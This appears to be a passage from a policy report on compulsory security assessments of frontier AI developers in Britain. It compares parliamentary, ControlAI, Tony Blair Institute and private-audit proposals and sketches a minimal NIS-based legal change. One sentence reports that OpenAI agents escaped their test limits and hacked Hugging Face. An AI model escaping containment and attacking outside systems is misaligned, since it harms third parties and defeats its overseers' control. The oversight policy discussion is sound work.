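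The NCSC already handles comparable secrets. It receives most CHECK reports on important systems, and it helps banks, energy companies and others after serious break-ins, when it may learn how the attackers got in. The Huawei centre, whose work GCHQ helped to direct, reported flaws to the network operators, and Huawei fixed them. There appears to be no public case of GCHQ exploiting what a British company had told the NCSC in confidence.

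There is no public case of GCHQ using companies' information against them, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because GCHQ would keep any such operation secret. The NCSC's incentives are more reassuring, because it depends on companies to report attacks and ask for help, and many would stop if they discovered such an operation.

This is a good answer for a British company that already deals with the NCSC, but a less convincing one for OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be trusting a foreign intelligence agency and might need to explain that to the US government. A leak would also be harder to remedy than one at a bank, which can change its passwords and compensate its customers, because an AI developer cannot recall stolen weights.

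### Safeguards for the company

*On-site review* would do the most to protect the report. Assessors would read documents and logs on Harrow Lane's own computers and take no copies away. The full report would stay with the company, and the government would get a summary with the grades and the deadlines for repairs. Officials who later doubted the summary would have to return to the company to check it. Harrow Lane could also log every file the assessors opened, which would discourage misuse. During a covert test, only the control group should see those logs, or the security team would know where to expect the attack.

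Security-cleared staff reduce the risk that an assessor is working for somebody else, but the Huawei centre found them hard to recruit. Clearance does not protect the data on a lost laptop, so assessors should also use equipment that the developer provides and keeps.

*Agreed redaction* would let the public learn something without helping attackers. In October 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review discloses that Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or vetoed it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. A veto would be a poor model for a security assessment, because a company could use it to suppress a bad result. Harrow Lane should be able to remove only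 details that would help an attacker, and the assessor should disclose whether the removals affected the published conclusions.

To address the conflict inside GCHQ, the developer could ask for a written promise that the NCSC would tell it about every weakness found during the assessment and keep the developer's information away from intelligence staff. Outsiders could not easily check whether GCHQ kept that promise, but the prime minister could direct the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to review compliance, because the Investigatory Powers Act lets the prime minister add to the commissioner's duties.

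Each assessor account should belong to one named person, give access only to the systems under review and expire at the end of the day. After the assessment, the company should close all the accounts, remove any tools the testers installed, and check a month later that the old logins no longer work.

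## Proposals to give the agencies a duty or a power

MPs, campaigners and researchers have proposed replacing voluntary testing of frontier AI with firmer arrangements. Most of them are worried about dangerous models, and only one of the main proposals explicitly covers how well a developer protects its own systems.

The most recent proposal is *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dated 18 November 2026. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has published *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated plan for a licensing regime, and the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (2026), a full draft law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society, argues for an AISI that is independent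 but does not regulate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, would give most of the assessment work to private auditors. The table also includes the government's own AI agent clause for comparison.

| Proposal | Who assesses | What they assess | On what authority | What follows a failure | Does it reach developer security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Government, with independent verifiers | Models, safety claims, internal use and containment | New legislation | Officials could restrict or halt deployment | Partly, depending on the drafting |
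| ControlAI's licensing plan | AISI, as a regulator | Models and developers' risk plans | Licences | No licence, or an order to shut down | Indirectly |
| ControlAI's draft bill | Home Office inspectors or another public authority | Signs of work towards superintelligence | A new Act | Suspension, prosecution | Inspectors could see it but would have no standard to enforce |
| Tony Blair Institute | Third parties, using AISI's methods | Models and safety practices | A statute for AISI without enforcement powers | Other regulators may act | Possibly, as a safety practice |
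| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors | The whole company | Contracts, encouraged by buyers and insurers | A poor report | Yes |
| AI agent clause | Whoever later regulations name | The agent, the network, or both | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Penalties, if regulations create them | Only after an incident |

### What the MPs found missing

The committee praises AISI but points out that it "is not a regulator". AISI has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, and nobody has to act if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework and wants the government to close them all. None is specifically about stolen weights, though several are closely related.

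One gap is that AISI has no statutory power to access models. Such a power would give its present work a firmer legal basis, but would not let anyone inspect the machines a model runs on.

Another is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. This could matter more for security, depending on what counts as a safety claim. If Harrow Lane's safety policy said that it can keep criminal gangs away from its weights, a verifier could demand evidence and perhaps a simulated attack. If the policy said only that Harrow Lane takes security seriously, the verifier would have almost nothing to check. A law that required checks only on the claims companies chose to make would encourage vaguer claims, so Parliament would also have to say which claims a developer must make.

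The committee also wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models, as well as containment measures. These would at least apply before release, and some of the containment measures, such as a cap on outgoing traffic, would also slow down a thief.

The MPs also want stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". Stealing a model has much the same result as publishing its weights, but without the developer's consent, so it would be odd for the law to require safeguards before a company publishes its weights but not against theft.

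Some of the other gaps affect security less directly. With better whistleblower protection, an engineer whose managers had ignored a weakness could report it. If developers were liable for damage done with stolen models, they and their insurers would want evidence that the weights were secure.

The committee thinks the UK may also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm. That could cover careless storage of model weights, because a thief could do a great deal of harm with a stolen model. But a general duty is easiest to enforce after the harm has happened. Requiring an assessment beforehand would take a law that names an assessor and gives it a right of entry.

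Others have made similar arguments without discussing company security. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body with powers over the entire AI supply chain. Ritchie objects in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI has no power to respond if it finds a serious risk. AISI would also have no power to respond if it found a serious weakness in a company's network.

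### ControlAI's two plans

Under ControlAI's licensing plan, AISI would become a regulator and issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if their machines could do more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second. This threshold is low, because a site exactly on it would have to run at full speed for more than three years to train a model that needed a training licence. Companies building on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased the model's capabilities. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model.

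ControlAI's plan would cover developer security through the training licence. Applicants would have to submit risk plans that match the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit, which included investing in protecting unreleased weights. AISI could therefore refuse a licence to a company that had no credible way to protect them. This would be a stronger sanction than most fines, because the company could not train its next model under the regime. But ControlAI does not propose testing whether a company's network is as secure as its risk plan describes.

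The compute licence might make a stolen model slightly harder to use. Data centres would have to check their customers' identities, so a thief would have more trouble renting British machines to run it on. The thief could, however, rent machines in another country.

ControlAI's draft bill has much stronger inspection powers and a narrower purpose. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Inspectors could enter business premises, examine equipment, systems and records, demand explanations, and operate and test any AI system. Anyone who obstructed them could go to prison for up to two years. The home secretary would be in charge but could hand enforcement to another public authority. The draft names neither AISI nor the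 NCSC.

An inspector with these powers could easily come across Harrow Lane's shared emergency account, but would be there to check compliance with the Act, which does not require companies to guard their weights. The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions for developers, but only against making AI better at dangerous skills such as hacking and manipulation, so a company could follow all of them without securing its weights.

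Under the draft, officials could use what they learned only for the purposes of the Act or to investigate offences under it. A similar rule for security assessments would help to reassure developers that GCHQ's intelligence staff would not get their network diagrams. The draft would also let inspectors forbid a company from watching their tests or keeping the detailed results. That makes sense if the aim is to stop developers training a model to pass, but it would not work well for a security assessment, because the company needs the details to fix the faults.

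### An AISI that does not regulate

The Tony Blair Institute published its paper in September 2024, when the government was drafting an AI bill. It recommended making AISI a statutory body with operational freedom from ministers, comparable to the National Physical Laboratory, which develops measurement standards. AISI would improve evaluation methods, promote international standards, and support outside assessments of models and of developers' safety practices. It could carry out assessments itself when they advanced its research. It would have no power to punish anyone, because enforcement would undermine its position as a trusted technical adviser.

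This is close to the NCSC's role in the CAF. If "safety practices" included security, AISI could help define a good assessment of a developer, and an approved firm could carry it out. The paper assigns cyber defence to existing bodies such as the NCSC, so the proposal was probably not meant to give AISI the lead on this.

The argument about trust is plausible but rests mostly on comparisons with other technical bodies. AISI's experience since then gives it some support. Anthropic and OpenAI showed AISI non-public details of their safeguards, and might have been slower to do so if AISI could fine them. An inspector with the power to demand documents still has to know that they exist, while people who trust an adviser will sometimes mention problems the adviser would never have thought to ask about.

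The paper also argued that a restrictive approach was not justified because the models of 2024 posed only limited risks to cyber and national security. AISI's test results since then, and its July 2026 incident, make that position hard to defend. The paper did accept that the country might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and that ministers might hold some powers in the meantime.

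The Tony Blair Institute also warned that governments do not always carry out such plans. An earlier body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was supposed to become independent but never did, which the paper says made it less effective. Two years later, AISI still has no statute and has moved closer to the centre of government.

### Private auditors and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine frontier developers much as accountants examine a company's finances. Auditors would get access to confidential information, compare a developer's practices with its own claims and with outside standards, and publish conclusions that others could rely on. The contributors come from more than two dozen organisations, including AI evaluators, universities and insurers, though not all of them endorse every claim.

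This proposal is the only one of the main proposals that clearly covers developer security. It lists four kinds of risk for auditors to examine: information security, including the theft of a model; misuse; unintended behaviour by AI systems; and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

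The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

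An AAL measures how good the audit is, while RAND's security levels (SLs) measure how strong an attacker the company can withstand. A thorough AAL-2 audit might conclude that Harrow Lane had reached only SL2. A claim of SL4 backed by an AAL-1 audit would deserve more suspicion, because it would depend largely on the company's word.

At Harrow Lane, an AAL-1 auditor might read the staff's summary of who can administer the cluster. An AAL-2 auditor, who has more access to non-public information and relies less on the company's statements, would be more likely to export the list of accounts and find the shared one. Neither could rule out a second cluster hidden by the company, which would take something like AAL-4 to do.

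Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. Harrow Lane's result might expire when the company moved its weights to new machines, even if the next yearly audit was months away. This is much better than a certificate with a fixed expiry date for a company that keeps rebuilding its systems.

A weakness of these audits is that the company being audited usually pays the auditor. The proposal would therefore require auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between audit jobs and industry. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. The NCSC already does something similar for penetration testers.

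Without a requirement, developers could refuse to be audited. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the companies they buy from, and that insurers' terms could give developers another incentive to take part. They also want legal protection for auditors acting in good faith, which would matter in Britain because the Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access to computers a crime.

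The closest existing practice is the "employee-like access" that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. Like METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, this access concerns the company's models, so an evaluator may know a great deal about them without ever having seen the access logs for the servers that hold them.

### The government's position since 2024

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful AI. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. By September, according to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, officials were planning a bill to do this and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body (one outside a ministry's direct control).

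Ministers have since moved away from that plan. In July 2025, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This approach cannot protect an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company is using it yet. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that close collaboration with the labs was "the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Superintelligent AI*). In June, a peer complained that the government had legislated on cyber security but hesitated to do so on AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

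Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the fullest defence of the voluntary approach on 8 July 2026, in evidence published in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had access to unreleased models because of a statute, and that Britain was the only one with pre-release access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said Britain had this access because AISI was good at its job, and he wanted evidence that a statute would work better.

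Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, was not convinced and said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it had too little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. But Narayan also described Britain's access as "very tenuous", as the White House demonstrated two months later.

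Narayan's argument is reasonable for model testing, where AISI had gained access through its skill, but it does not work for developer security. Britain has no comparable record of examining companies' defences by agreement, so a new law would have no successful arrangement to disrupt.

Over the summer, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after this (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

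*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan then told an event at the Labour conference that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the necessary power and data centres, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law, because training on unlicensed material usually exposes a company to a civil claim from the copyright owner and is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright law also does not require developers to protect their model weights from theft.

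The tone had changed by 12 October, when Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks they create. He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and the changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that became the AI agent clause, but he did not promise a bill on frontier AI.

The government would normally have until mid-January 2027 to reply to the committee's report. The nearest thing to an early response is *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November. In it, Andy Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks of their models. Another includes keeping AI out of the hands of bad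 actors, which a developer with weak security might fail to do.

Together, these aims could justify independent checks on how developers protect their weights. But they are aims for a negotiation, and the only independent evaluation Burnham offered the companies was of their models. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with one more amendment, which would commit the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules. That would not bring AI developers under the rules either. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December.

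### Objections and replies

#### Companies may tell the NCSC less

If the NCSC could punish companies, they might stop asking it for help. A developer that found an intruder would want the NCSC's advice straight away, but its lawyers might want to decide what to admit before contacting the agency. The Tony Blair Institute's argument about AISI applies at least as strongly to the NCSC, since companies already tell it about their most sensitive security problems.

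Enforcement should go to a separate regulator, as in telecoms, where Ofcom enforces the law and the NCSC gives technical advice. This separation works only if companies trust it, so the law should stop the NCSC from passing on what a company tells it voluntarily during an incident, unless the company agrees. The regulator could still use what it found in its own inspections.

#### There are not enough qualified people

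The Huawei centre needed about 40 staff to examine one company's products. Examining three AI developers on the same scale would take about 120, and few people have both the right skills and a security clearance.

The comparison with Huawei probably exaggerates the shortage. The Huawei staff read source code for dozens of products, whereas a security assessment would concentrate on the systems around the weights, and a yearly simulated attack does not need a permanent staff of 40. Approved firms could do most of the work, forming joint teams where no single firm had all the skills. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite its lower salaries. Still, the shortage is a good reason to begin with a few developers and the defences that matter most, because if Parliament demanded full assessments of every AI company next year, most of the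 assessments would be superficial.

#### Developers may delay their UK releases

According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, developers have delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK. A new legal duty might increase that share, and British customers would then wait longer for better tools, including tools for defending their own networks.

Britain had no law on frontier AI, so something else must explain that figure. The EU has such a law, but its figure is only four percentage points higher, and that difference could have other causes. The percentages also count both delays and refusals, although refusals are much worse for customers.

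The design of the duty matters more than these averages. If a company had to pass an assessment before each British release, it could avoid or postpone the assessment by releasing elsewhere first. If the duty depended on keeping weights or staff in Britain, delaying a release would not avoid the assessment. The company might be tempted to move the weights or staff abroad, which would be a bigger and more expensive decision than delaying a release, but also a greater loss to Britain.

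#### Washington may object

The White House has interrupted AISI's access to American models once, and it might be less tolerant of a British law that sent inspectors into American companies. If a British legal duty conflicted with an American request, a developer would probably comply with the request, because the US government can restrict its exports. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the strongest models.

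A British law could avoid much of this conflict by covering only what is in Britain: copies of the weights, the machines that hold them, and staff with access to them. The US government would have less reason to object to Britain inspecting a building in London than a computing cluster in Texas. The regulator could also accept a recent assessment by an American body if it covered the same matters and the regulator could read the full report. This would leave American authorities to oversee the most important American systems, but a British law could do little about those anyway.

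### The smallest legal change: an analysis

The following analysis sets out the minimum Parliament would have to change to make a security assessment compulsory. No official body has proposed these changes.

Giving AISI a statutory right to test models would not be enough, for the reasons above. Turning the NCSC into a regulator would be more than enough, and would damage its relationship with companies. The simplest method is to make frontier developers regulated persons under the NIS regime, because its inspectors already have the power to order security tests. The law would need three additions:

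1. **A definition of who is covered.** This could be any company that keeps the unpublished weights of a frontier model in the UK, or whose UK staff can reach such weights elsewhere. ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would do as a first test of what counts as frontier. Ministers should be able to change it on AISI's advice, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less training.
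2. **A duty to protect the weights themselves.** The company would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures against anyone copying or altering them without permission, even if no service stopped working.
3. **A named regulator.** Ofcom would be a sensible choice because it already has the power to order simulated attacks on telecoms companies.

Neither the NCSC nor AISI would need new powers. The NCSC could write a CAF profile for developers, adding the missing outcome on preventing weights from being copied out, and approve the firms that carry out the tests. AISI could advise on which models to cover and whether a stand-in for the weights was realistic enough. Ofcom would choose the testing firm, agree the scope, read the full report and set deadlines for fixes.

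At Harrow Lane, Ofcom could order a test in which the testers started with an administrator's session and tried to copy a stand-in out of the cluster. If they succeeded, the company would have to fix the weakness or face a fine. The power to order a repeat test would probably matter more than the fine, but Parliament might want to raise the present maximum of £17 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

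Google DeepMind would have to protect any copies it kept in Britain and its London staff's access to copies abroad. An American company with only a London office would have to show that its researchers' accounts and laptops were secure. In both cases, testers would still need the owner's permission before accessing any machine abroad.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is probably too close to the end of its passage for Parliament to add all this. If the final Act lets ministers extend the regime to new activities by regulations, they may be able to make these changes that way. Otherwise, Parliament would have to pass another bill, though a short one.
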